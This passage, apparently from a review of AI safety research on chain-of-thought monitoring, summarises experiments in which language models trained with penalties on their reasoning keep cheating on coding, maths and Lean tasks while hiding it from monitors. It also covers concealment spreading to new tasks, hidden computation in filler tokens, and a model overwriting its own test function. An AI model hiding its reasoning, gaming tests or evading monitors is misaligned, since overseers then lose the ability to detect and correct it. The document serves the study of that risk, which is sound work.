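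A larger penalty does not help much. On the hard task, any penalty above about 0.12 makes the unmentioned exploit earn more reward on average than the open one. But the penalty would have to exceed 12, or twelve times the reward for passing, before honest work earned more than the unmentioned exploit. Even that assumes the monitor never flags honest work. If it flags honest work 5% of the time, as often as it flags the unmentioned exploit, the penalty lowers the average reward for both equally, and no penalty is large enough to make honest work earn more.

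Better detection helps only if the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 0.5, an unmentioned exploit would earn 0.40, still more than honest work, even if the monitor caught every one. With a penalty of 1, the monitor would have to catch more than 60% of unmentioned exploits, from reasoning that doesn't mention them, to make them earn less than honest work.

The order in which a model finds open and concealed exploits also matters. A penalty can reduce cheating while the model has found only open exploits, then stop working once it finds a concealed one. In Anwar and colleagues' coding experiment, cheating fell for roughly the first 400 training steps and then returned.

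### When the two rewards conflict

In the easy task, the model can accurately describe the behaviour that earns the most reward without losing points. In the hard task, that behaviour is an exploit, and describing it accurately will usually lose the model half a point. The general condition for harm is that *text that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the task reward*. The model must then give up some task reward or text score, or write text that does not match what it does. Only the mismatch loses no reward, because neither term in $R$ depends on whether the text is accurate. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) also study how to predict when training will harm monitorability.

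Anwar and colleagues explain the differences between their own experiments in much the same way. In the coding task, a model can satisfy both rewards by writing genuine code and explaining it truthfully. They also built a task with no such solution, in which the model had to solve simple equations correctly while writing reasoning that led the monitor to predict wrong answers.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) describe the problem as one of reuse. Training shapes the chain of thought to help produce a high-reward output, and a monitor later uses the same text to predict something about that output. This works only if training happened to preserve the information the monitor needs. A task reward does not specifically reinforce keeping that information, and a penalty on the chain of thought's content can reinforce removing it.

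Process rewards differ in when they conflict with the reward for the task's outcome. A requirement to reason in English seldom conflicts with it, because the model can usually express the same reasoning in English. A reward for correct steps conflicts if the grader marks down a method that works. A length penalty conflicts when a full account of the reasoning is too long, and a content penalty conflicts when the forbidden content is part of the reasoning that earns the highest outcome reward.

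That content doesn't have to be misconduct. Suppose a grader deducts points for hesitation, and a model writes, "I'm not sure this handles negative numbers." If the model has to check this doubt for its code to pass the tests, it can earn both rewards only by checking without saying so. If it can't do that, it has to either accept the deduction or stop checking.

Whether there is a conflict also depends on how good the model is. A model whose honest success rate rises from 30% to 95% no longer gains by cheating. But a question doesn't change the model in training if all 16 attempts at it earn the same reward, because every $A_i$ is then zero. Developers therefore have a reason to train on questions that the model sometimes fails, and an exploit is most likely to raise the reward on these questions. Anwar and colleagues used hard questions to encourage cheating in their mathematics experiment.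 They accepted any negative number as a correct answer and kept only questions that another small model had solved in at most 10% of its tries.

### Where the reasoning can go

If a model stops writing down a reasoning step, it must either skip the step or do it elsewhere, most obviously in the computation that produces each token.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, measured how much of this hidden computation models can use. They asked 13 leading models to multiply large numbers, work through nested arithmetic, and count the variables in a piece of code, answering immediately without writing out any reasoning. In some trials, they placed a string of irrelevant words or numbers, such as a list of animals, before the answer. The string was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any particular one,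 but it gave the model more tokens over which to compute.

Accuracy rose by up to 13 percentage points with the filler text. Claude Opus 4.5 could also use the filler to make its answers satisfy a hidden arithmetic rule without solving fewer of the main problems. A monitor reading the text would have seen only the filler.

Hidden reasoning about the question doesn't explain all of the gain. In one multiplication test, filler tokens still helped the open model Qwen3-235B when researchers blocked those tokens from drawing on any earlier text. The filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. Reinforcement learning made the same model strongly favor certain filler, but produced no benefit that lasted into testing. Filler also helped much less than an ordinary chain of thought.

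Much of that shortfall arises because a Transformer has to write out long series of dependent steps. Extra tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel, but filler tokens are fixed in advance, so the model can't use them to record the result of one step for the next.

In the equation task, a model with 3 billion parameters under pressure to mislead the monitor left some of its working out of the text and did it internally. Its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. A model with 7 billion parameters could mislead the monitor with a smaller loss of accuracy. How much written steps limit concealment therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

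A model can also move its reasoning outside the monitored text. In some runs of the equation experiment, the model put its working outside the tags that marked the chain of thought, so the monitor received an incomplete solution. The researchers excluded those runs from their results.

A model might also write text that means one thing to it and something else to a reader. In a few runs that also rewarded reasoning that predicts the answer, the 3-billion-parameter model wrote mistakes into its working and then ignored them when it answered. In one run the text became a kind of code, but the model did badly at the equations. Leaving something out is evidently much easier for small models than encoding it.

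### What written steps don't guarantee

A model that needs its chain of thought to reach the answer may still not need to write down the part that a monitor is checking for. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity, using a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that checks whether a patient's age affected the diagnosis.

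- **Level 0:** The model may be able to make the diagnosis with no reasoning at all, so the text may be a justification it wrote afterwards.
- **Level 1:** It needs the reasoning to reach the diagnosis, perhaps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but it could still take age into account in a single internal step at the end.
- **Level 2:** Age affects the diagnosis through the written reasoning, but possibly only by tilting many steps that are about something else.
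- **Level 3:** The model has to devote a long enough run of consecutive tokens mainly to thinking about age.

The researchers tested the first three levels. In one experiment, they had Qwen3-8B, a small model, choose among ten thyroid conditions. They removed one fact at a time from each patient's record and compared how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of being right without reasoning.

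The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either as a factor. The researchers then took reasoning the model had written without one of these facts and added it at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence had therefore come through the written reasoning without being stated there.

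These models had at most 31 billion parameters, the subject was harmless, and nobody had penalised their reasoning for this experiment. The results show that reasoning text can omit an influence without any pressure to do so. By analogy, a model that slightly favoured one supplier throughout a long comparison might never mention the preference. A plan to disable a security system over many dependent steps would be much harder to leave out. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at Level 3 when the required run of tokens is long enough. They make an exception for models whose training has put direct pressure on the reasoning, which is the case that matters most here.

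The existing protection is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than the researchers had expected. Pachocki and colleagues found some of the causes. Models do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make it easier for a model to control what its reasoning contains.

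Longer reasoning still makes concealment harder. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models could leave out specified content on instruction but had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. A different architecture could remove that difficulty. Korbak and colleagues point to experimental designs that pass long series of internal results from step to step as numbers instead of words, and such a model might not need to write any of its reasoning.

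If a model writes out less of its reasoning, that doesn't prove its developer penalised the text. Mills reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and the company did not intend this.

### How much a monitor can gain from the text

Anwar and colleagues use information theory to describe what a monitor loses when reasoning no longer appears in the text. They call the prompt $X$, the reasoning $Z$, the output $O$, and the property the monitor wants to detect $Y$. In the coding task, $X$ is the problem with its visible tests, $O$ is the code, and $Y$ is whether the code is a cheat. The model writes $Z$ after reading $X$, and it writes $O$ after reading both. $Y$ depends only on $X$ and $O$.

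Now compare two ideal monitors, each of which makes the best possible use of what it sees. One sees only the prompt, and the other also sees the reasoning. The difference between their accuracies, $\delta$, is the gain from reading the reasoning, and it has a limit:

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

The term $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the mutual information between the reasoning and the property, given the prompt. It measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about whether the code is a cheat, when the reader already knows the problem. It can't be negative, because an ideal monitor can ignore text that doesn't help.

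The upper limit holds because reading the reasoning can improve a guess only as far as it changes the probabilities of "cheat" and "honest". Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how large that change can be for a given amount of information gained. Averaging over all prompts and chains of thought then gives the formula.

Suppose a model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs on one problem. A monitor that sees only the problem should always guess "honest", which is right 80% of the time. Suppose also that the only informative part of the reasoning is a sentence about cheating, which appears in 180 of the cheating runs and 40 of the honest ones. A monitor that guesses "cheating" only when this sentence appears is right 94% of the time, a gain of 14 percentage points. The mutual information is 0.30 (using natural logarithms), so the formula's upper limit on the gain is 78 points.

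If training removes the sentence from all but 18 of the cheating runs and from every honest run, the information drops to 0.03, the limit to 24 points, and the actual gain to 1.8 points. The formula is very loose here, since a monitor that starts at 80% can't gain more than 20 points anyway. The formula becomes useful as the information approaches zero, because the gain must then approach zero too, however capable the monitor is.

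### Information about the output is not enough

Reasoning can say a lot about an output without saying anything about the property that matters. Anwar and colleagues show this by splitting the information into two parts:

$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{the whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{cheat or not}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{everything else}}$$

The left side is everything a reader can learn about the code from the reasoning. On the right, the first term is what the reader can learn about whether the code is a cheat, and the second is what the reader can learn about its other features. For example, "I'll name the function largest and use an if statement" makes the code easier to predict, but it could come before either an honest function or a cheating one, so the second term is positive and the first may be zero.

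If the reasoning carries no information about the code, both terms on the right are zero and no monitor can gain anything from it. Monitoring therefore requires reasoning that carries information about the output, but that information isn't sufficient. Reasoning that the model must write out to do a task meets this condition, but so does a justification it writes for an answer it has already worked out. In Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiment, for example, the answer depended on reasoning that didn't reveal the influence in question.

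This account covers only properties of the output. If a model considers a cheat, rejects it and writes the honest function, $Y$ is "honest". Training could remove every trace of the cheat from the text without reducing $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. It could also remove a doubt that the model raises and settles without changing the code. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the aim is to monitor the process of computation or the model itself.

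Reading the reasoning can help a monitor even when the output is available, because the reasoning may present the same fact in an easier form. An ideal monitor wouldn't need this help. Since $Y$ depends only on the output and the prompt, an ideal monitor that sees both can do at least as well as one that sees the prompt and the reasoning. But a real monitor might miss a disguised cheat in 500 lines of code and still understand "I'll just return the two expected values." If a penalty removes that sentence but leaves the code unchanged, the monitor loses the easier evidence of the cheat.

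### Two ways a real monitor falls short

A real monitor does worse than the ideal one for two reasons, and together they limit the loss of accuracy:

$$\text{loss of accuracy} \le \sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}$$

The **information gap** measures how far the monitor's prediction of the output, based on the reasoning, differs from what the model is likely to produce. It is large when the monitor misinterprets the reasoning, for example because the model uses words in a private sense. The **elicitation error** measures how far the monitor's judgement of an output differs from the correct one. A monitor may predict the code correctly but misjudge it, because the reasoning contains a plausible excuse or a hidden instruction to report no problem.

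To reduce the information gap, a developer can train the monitor on examples of the model's reasoning and outputs, or use the model as its own monitor, which in theory removes the gap. To reduce elicitation error, they can use a more capable monitor, give it more time to reason, or ask it better questions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which are not very good at encoding their reasoning.

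Penalising a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning can lead it to write more text that the monitor misreads and more excuses that the monitor believes, because both avoid the penalty. The penalty can also favour reasoning that leaves out the evidence, which gives even an ideal monitor less information to use. Better monitors can partly correct the first two problems, but they can't recover evidence that is missing from the reasoning. The developer would have to look for it in the code, the model's other actions or its internal computation.

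## Experiments that scored the reasoning directly

Baker and colleagues (2025) raised the main concern about scoring chains of thought. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) summarises it as the risk that rewarding or penalising the text will make the model obfuscate its reasoning without stopping the bad behaviour. Later experiments test this by training copies of the same model with and without this scoring.

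### Three tasks with a flaw in the reward

Anwar and colleagues made this comparison on three tasks. The first was the coding task with two visible tests and a hidden one. The second was a mathematics task in which the answer checker accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The third was to translate mathematical statements into Lean, a programming language for writing theorems that a computer can check. The reward for this task depended only on whether the translation compiled, so a trivial statement unrelated to the original earned the full reward.

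On each task, one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained and another of the same size acted as the monitor. In the coding task, the model gained a point if the monitor cleared its reasoning and lost a point if the monitor flagged it. Being flagged instead of cleared therefore lowered the model's score by two points, twice what it could earn by passing the tests.

The table shows how the models behaved at the end of training, averaged over three runs for mathematics and coding and two runs for Lean. "Solved" means the model did the task properly. For Lean, a separate language model judged whether the translation was faithful to the original.

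| Task | Reward | Cheated | Solved | Monitor was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Outcome only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% |
| Mathematics | Outcome and monitor | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| Coding | Outcome only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% |
| Coding | Outcome and monitor | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% |
| Lean | Outcome only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% |
| Lean | Outcome and monitor | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

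In the coding task, the penalty reduced cheating by about a quarter, and the model solved many more problems. But undetected cheating rose at least fivefold. Without the penalty, the monitor was wrong about 7.5% of attempts, so it missed cheating in at most that share. With the penalty, it was wrong about 71.5%. Even if it wrongly flagged every attempt in which the model did not cheat, it must have missed cheating in at least 43.5% of all attempts.

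These accuracy figures depend on how often the model cheats. When it cheats 95.7% of the time, a monitor that flags everything is right 95.7% of the time, so the 92.5% in the table doesn't prove that the monitor could tell cheating from honest work before the penalty. After the penalty, its 28.5% is about what it would have scored by flagging nothing.

On the other two tasks, the monitor was already doing badly without the penalty, so the penalty accounts only for the further decline. In Lean, the penalty also came with more cheating, and Anwar and colleagues found the same in another model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. By the end, Gemma cheated in 83.2% of attempts without the penalty and 97.6% with it, and the monitor's accuracy was 17.1% without the penalty and 1.9% with it.

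Fixing the outcome reward worked much better than penalising the text. When the hidden test counted towards the reward, the coding model cheated in 7.0% of attempts and solved 78.3% of the problems. The comparison is a little unfair, since a developer who had such a test would have used it from the start.

The penalised reasoning also looked better than the reasoning it replaced. Another language model rated how completely each chain of thought covered the steps to the final answer, on a scale from 0 to 4. With the monitor's verdict in the reward, the average rating rose from 0.8 to 1.7 in coding and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics, and stayed at about 1 in Lean. The text remained very easy to read. In the coding task, the penalised models wrote the longest chains of thought of any that Anwar and colleagues trained. This may be partly because the monitor's instructions for that task counted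 the lack of a detailed general solution as a sign of cheating. The hidden test shows that most of the code was still a cheat, although anyone who judged the training by reading samples would probably have thought it a success.

### When the penalty worked

Anwar and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with a different monitor, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Under the original instructions, it flagged 53.1% of the solutions that involved no cheating. They then rewrote the instructions to describe the flaw in the reward and to require clear evidence that the monitored model was exploiting it, which lowered the false alarm rate to 13.4%.

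In two of the three runs with this monitor in the reward, cheating stayed low, the monitor was usually right, and the model gave about as many correct answers as it did with an accurate outcome reward. In the third run, the model ended up cheating on nearly every problem, and the monitor's accuracy collapsed.

The three runs used the same model, problems and monitor, and differed only in random choices made during training. This fits the earlier point about the order in which a model finds honest work, open exploits and concealed ones. It also creates a practical problem, because a developer who looked only at the monitor's verdicts would see few flags in all three runs. A developer who knew enough about the flaw to write those instructions could usually fix the reward instead.

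Better monitoring made less difference elsewhere. In the coding task, cheating returned despite the Llama monitor. In the equation task, which openly rewarded misleading the monitor, Anwar and colleagues warned the monitor to expect missing steps. The 7-billion-parameter model then took much longer to mislead the monitor, but eventually did so in 90% of cases.

### A model whose cheating almost never showed

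In their follow-up study, Anwar and colleagues needed a model that obfuscated heavily so they could test a repair. They trained three Qwen models on the coding task with the monitor's verdict in the reward, and kept the one that was cheating most at the end of training. They then gave it 192 problems it had not seen, with four attempts at each.

The model cheated in 663 of the 768 attempts (86.3%) and produced code that passed all the tests in 11.2%. The monitor flagged 9 of the 663 cheating attempts (1.4%) and 3 of the 105 others (2.9%), so it was no more likely to flag cheating than anything else. Its g-mean² was about 0.013. A developer who relied on the monitor's 12 flags would have estimated the rate of cheating at 1.6%.

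These rates are not typical, because Anwar and colleagues deliberately chose the worst of three models. In their earlier coding experiment, the three penalised runs averaged 72% cheating and varied a good deal. The selected model does show that this kind of training can reduce a monitor's detection rate to almost nothing, and that the effect persists on new problems of the same type.

### Whether concealment spreads to other tasks

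Hadida and colleagues (2026) studied whether concealment learned on some tasks carries over to different kinds of tasks. They used Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Each question came with extra information that pointed to a wrong or improper answer. The models had instructions to ignore this information but received a reward for using it.

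In one set, the information was a grader's incorrect scores for the answers. In another, it was the user's own opinion. A third asked the model to choose between pieces of code and included a few tests that a faulty piece would pass. In the fourth, a morally corrupt option benefited the user.

The researchers trained each model on three of the sets, mixed with 800 ordinary questions, and tested it on the fourth. They held out each set in turn and repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested the models on medical questions in which the user stated a false and dangerous belief. None of the models had trained on questions like these.

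In one part of the study, a second language model read the chain of thought and deducted points if it revealed that the model being trained was using the extra information. In the other part, the penalty applied only to a summary written after the reasoning. Under the direct penalty, models gave the improper answer almost every time on the training tasks, and the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. Cheating also remained high and detection near zero on the held-out set and the medical questions, where the reasoning sometimes included a show of uncertainty.

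The high rate of cheating is unsurprising because this task, unlike the coding task, offered no honest way to earn the task reward, so the penalty could change little except the text. More importantly, the change in the text carried over to tasks where the model had not been penalised.

Concealment may have spread because the extra information always stood between the same pair of tags during training, so the models could have learned never to mention anything inside those tags. The researchers tested this by rewriting the held-out questions to give the information in ordinary prose. For the 8-billion-parameter model, concealment still carried over, though more weakly, when the held-out set was the one with code or the one with grader's scores. It did not carry over to users' opinions, and the results for the morally corrupt options showed no clear pattern. The tags therefore explain only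 part of the spread.

The published graphs are good evidence that concealment can spread to unfamiliar tasks. They show the clearest of the four runs, though, so they are poor evidence of how often it spreads. Hadida and colleagues describe the result as a demonstration of a failure, not an estimate of how common it is in commercial training.

### Easy exploits and small models

All of these cheats take very little thought. A model can return two fixed numbers, write a minus sign or pick the option the user prefers without working anything out first. Even for honest solutions to the coding problems, written reasoning barely helped. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 69.4% of them at the first attempt with reasoning and 68.4% without. Reasoning helped more on the mathematics problems, where it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in four attempts from 16%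 to 34%, but the exploit in that task still required no reasoning.

The experiments therefore show that a penalty can easily remove a model's habit of mentioning a cheat, but they provide little evidence about cheats that need written reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that models have more trouble evading a monitor when the task requires computation in the chain of thought.

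The researchers also made sure that their models would cheat, but models can find exploits without this help. In another coding environment, Qwen3-4B learned within about 100 training steps, without hints or examples, to overwrite the function that tested its code. It went on to do this 79% of the time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes three environments of this more realistic kind, including one in which a medical chatbot can earn reward by flattering the user. It also warns that researchers still know little about how to use monitors well during training.

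The largest model in the penalty experiments had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and the monitors were small too. It isn't clear how size would change the results, since a more capable model has less need to cheat but may also be better at hiding its cheating.

### Process rewards that improved the reasoning

Rewarding sound reasoning steps has had better results. In mathematics, sound steps usually help a model reach the right answer, so the score for the reasoning text rarely conflicts with the reward for the outcome.

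In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) described a model they had trained with rewards only for correct final answers. It sometimes went through a few confused steps and then wrote the correct result without a valid derivation. They called these jumps miracle steps.

Many miracle steps probably come from memory. When the model had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems whose solutions reached the correct answer but were flawed in other ways. A reward based only on the final answer scores a remembered answer the same as a derived one.

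They then trained a second copy of the 4-billion-parameter model on a process reward alone. A grading model scored each full written solution from 0 to 10 against a checklist for that problem. Compared with the copy trained on final answers, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and skipped checks, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero, fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attributed to the model's more detailed solutions.

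The model also solved more problems. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both correct and soundly argued rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one correct answer, whether or not the argument was sound, rose from about 58% to 84%. The second increase would not be expected from a model that had only learned to write convincing derivations for answers it remembered.

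Among the solutions that received full marks, 17.6% reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the checklists, supplied the marks used to train the grader and judged the final results, so the same flaws in its judgement could have affected all three. Human annotators who checked a sample of its judgements did not find that it favoured the new method.

A reward for good reasoning can still go wrong if it credits the wrong signs of quality. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied an existing method that adds up checklist marks and applies the total to the whole response. The total gave credit for visible effort such as correcting and rechecking, so the trained model rechecked a great deal, whether or not there was anything to correct. On the 2025 AIME, 48.1% of its attempts fell into loops of rewriting and rechecking,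 and many of them never finished. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also learned to recheck its work, but its training rewarded this only when it led to a correct answer.

Applying one score to a whole response also treats its good and bad steps alike. To see how often this matters, Xie and colleagues had a judge check every step of 1,000 solutions. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

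Their own method attaches each mark to the step that earned it. They replaced the usual advantage $A_i$ with

$$\hat{A}_i^{(t)} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \tilde{r}_i^{(t)}$$

Here $A_i^{\text{outcome}}$ depends almost entirely on whether the final answer is correct, and slightly on format. The term $\tilde{r}_i^{(t)}$ is the mark for the step that contains token $t$, relative to the marks for the corresponding step in other attempts at the same problem. A step that gets the same mark in every attempt adds nothing. Because the two parts have separate averages, a high checklist mark can't distort the comparison of answers.

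With this reward, looping fell from 48.1% to 26.5%, and the share of attempts with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. Compared with the older method, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 3.6 percentage points higher for a model with 8 billion parameters and 2.8 points higher for one with 32 billion. The new method also did best on three of four coding tests. But looping in a quarter of attempts is still a lot, and it suggests that the reward continued to encourage some display of effort.

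The results of Mang and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues are evidence that a process reward can make written reasoning sounder, but neither study measured whether that reasoning would reveal that a model was cheating. Xie and colleagues also switched off the models' separate thinking mode, so they scored the solution that a user would see.

Fu and colleagues trained models to reason more informatively. They wrote pairs of prompts, one plain and one with an addition such as a suggested answer, new evidence or an incentive to deceive. One of their training methods used reinforcement learning to reward chains of thought that described the part the addition had played. Monitorability generally improved across several models and monitors, though by varying amounts.

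They also found that the usual way of scoring such experiments can overstate how well a monitor works. In the earlier example, a model gives the hinted answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 20% without it, so the hint causes the answer in 40% of runs. A monitor gets full credit for flagging two-thirds of the hinted answers, which is also 40% of runs. Those flags might all fall on answers that the hint caused, but up to half of them could fall on answers that the model would have given anyway. The monitor's true detection rate could therefore be anywhere between 50% and 100%.

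Fu and colleagues therefore report scores based on both limits. Both scores generally rose after training, so the improvement doesn't depend on the more generous way of counting. This doesn't prove that the monitor detected a larger share of the answers the additions caused, because the true rate could lie anywhere between the limits both before and after training.

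## How scoring only the answer can change the reasoning

Scoring only the model's answer avoids the direct pressure of a content penalty. The reasoning can still change, because training adjusts parameters that the model uses for all its text, including the parts no grader reads. Researchers call this spillover. In some experiments, spillover left almost no sign of cheating in the reasoning, but in others, training on answers alone made the reasoning more informative.

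### Two routes from the answer to the reasoning

Suppose a model writes reasoning $z$ and then output $o$ for a prompt $x$. One training step moves its parameters, $\theta$, roughly in this direction:

$$A\,\Big[\,\underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reasoning term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z)}_{\text{output term}}\,\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of text, and $\nabla_\theta$ marks the change in the parameters that raises that probability fastest. As before, $A$ is the attempt's reward minus the group's average. It now depends only on the output, but it still multiplies both terms.

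Scoring only the answer can change the reasoning because the model uses the same parameters to write both. Suppose training teaches a model not to write "I chose B because the leaked scores favour it" in its answers. Similar sentences may then become rarer in the reasoning too, since some of the same parameters help produce them. The size of this effect depends on how differently the model treats the two texts. Korbak and colleagues warned that this could happen when developers train outputs to satisfy a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like.

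Scoring only the answer can change the reasoning even if the model's habits for writing the two are entirely separate. The model draws on its reasoning when it writes the answer, so an admission in the reasoning makes one in the answer more likely. If a grader penalises admissions in the answer, attempts with no admission in the reasoning score higher on average, and training reinforces that reasoning along with the answer.

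Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model always picks the option favoured by some leaked scores, which earns 1 point, and then writes a summary for the user. A grader deducts 0.5 if the summary mentions the scores, which it does 60% of the time when the reasoning mentions them and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Attempts then earn 0.70 on average if the reasoning mentions the scores and 0.95 if it doesn't. This gap of 0.25 is half what a perfect grader of the reasoning would produce with the same deduction, even though the summary grader never reads the reasoning.

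This gap closes if the model learns to keep its summaries clean whatever its reasoning contains. But it learns this through the output term, and the habit can then spread to its reasoning through the shared parameters, unless the developer has separated the reasoning from the summaries in training.

Yong and colleagues credit Drori and colleagues (2025) with documenting obfuscation that arose from supervising only the output.

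### A penalty on the summary alone

Hadida and colleagues tested spillover in the other part of their study of unfamiliar tasks. There, they penalized only the summary the model wrote for the user if it revealed the extra information. They made this penalty stricter than the one they used on the reasoning, because commercial training usually puts more pressure on final outputs.

The reasoning stopped revealing the cheating anyway. The change carried over to the held-out questions and the medical questions, where the models still chose improper answers. In one medical example, the reasoning expressed confusion about basic first aid for burns, and the model then chose essential oils, the answer that matched the user's belief. Other obfuscated reasoning in the study consisted of remarks about the question's grammar, or looked like a normal attempt to answer it but never mentioned the information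 the model was using.

The reward also depended on the length of the chain of thought, though not its content, so the reasoning was not completely unscored. The results fit both routes and don't show which mattered more. The published graphs again show the clearest of four runs. The summary penalty may not fully explain why the reasoning stopped revealing the exploit, because this can happen without any penalty.

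### Silence without any penalty

In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean tasks, the models trained on the outcome reward alone often wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, with correct intermediate steps, and then gave an output that exploited the flaw. The final cheating rates and monitor accuracy imply that the monitor missed at least 68% of the cheating in mathematics and at least 81% in Lean.

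This reward did not penalize admissions, so pressure to produce a clean answer can't explain the result. More likely, the reward gave the model no reason to keep the two texts connected. Once any negative number passes, a model can write much the same solution as before and change only the final answer. The solution no longer helps it earn the reward, but training does not tend to replace it with an account of the exploit.

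The monitor's accuracy fell sharply during training, and so did the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. Either could happen without any change in the reasoning. A monitor that flags almost nothing becomes less accurate as cheating becomes more common. And if a model answers −1 to every question, a reader can predict the output without the reasoning, so the mutual information is zero even if the reasoning openly describes the exploit. The samples of reasoning are better evidence, because they show a solution that doesn't match the answer. The mathematics experiment may still exaggerate the effect, because its instructions included a hint about the flaw and the model didn't have to work it out in its reasoning.

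In the coding task, by contrast, the monitor caught most of the cheating with the outcome reward alone. But its instructions counted missing detail as a sign of cheating, so it may have been flagging reasoning that lacked detail rather than admissions of cheating.

Outcome rewards could also make reasoning harder to read over time. Korbak and colleagues note that in earlier training methods, people had written or judged nearly all the material, which favoured readable text. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is readable. Earlier research suggests that language models trained on outcomes can drift away from legible English, and greatly increasing this kind of training might do the same to reasoning models.

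### When training on answers helps

Researchers had also noticed that monitorability often rises early in ordinary reinforcement learning, and some called this a "free gift". In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested when it happens. They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Instruction-following answers had to meet stated constraints, such as a set number of paragraphs. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

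They measured g-mean² mainly by adding hints to test questions. The table gives the change in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests of science, code, general knowledge and medical knowledge.

| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further change, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
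| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in monitorability came early, after which it levelled off with science data and slipped with mathematics data. The method of counting may overstate this pattern because the early figure is the best result from the first 300 steps. Random variation alone could make that figure positive, and a chance peak early on would make later results look worse.

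Varied data seems to have mattered most in the later steps, when training on the full mixture brought larger gains than training on any single kind of data. Instruction-following data had the clearest benefit. Adding it to the mixture raised the highest g-mean² from 0.54 to 0.63 in the larger model and from 0.42 to 0.50 in the smaller one. It also helped as a later stage, with the models reaching 0.64 and 0.57, respectively, after 600 steps on the other three kinds of data and then 600 on instruction following. These runs were 50% longer than the others, so the extra training may account for some of the difference.

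Xiong and colleagues suggest that strict constraints on the answer make the reasoning and the output agree more closely. General ability doesn't explain the benefit, since training on instruction following alone made the smaller model's reasoning easier to monitor but made the model substantially worse at other tasks. Skill at following instructions didn't reliably predict monitorability either.

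A sound reward did not always make reasoning more informative either. Training on science made the larger model's reasoning slightly less informative on science questions, and much less informative on code questions and on tests of whether a model was deliberately underperforming.

The difficulty of the training problems also had a large effect on monitorability. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics problems that it originally solved at least half the time. Its average g-mean² was 0.39, compared with 0.21 after training on problems that it originally solved half the time or less. On mathematics tests, the scores were 0.45 and 0.06, respectively. They suspect that the model succeeded too rarely on hard problems to develop consistent patterns of reasoning. Cheating also helps a model most on hard problems, so developers who train on them may lose monitorability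 for both reasons.

Allowing longer responses during training had a smaller effect. When the limit rose from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average g-mean² fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while task performance improved slightly. Long reasoning can be repetitive or unfocused, so it is not necessarily more informative.

Part of the "free gift" may come from how monitorability is tested. Apart from a narrowing in the range of responses, the best predictor of monitorability was how heavily the model drew on the prompt while writing its reasoning and its answer. The hints were in the prompt, so a model that draws more on the prompt may mention them more often, even if its answer depends no more on its reasoning than before. Models that drew more on their reasoning when writing the answer tended to score lower on monitorability.

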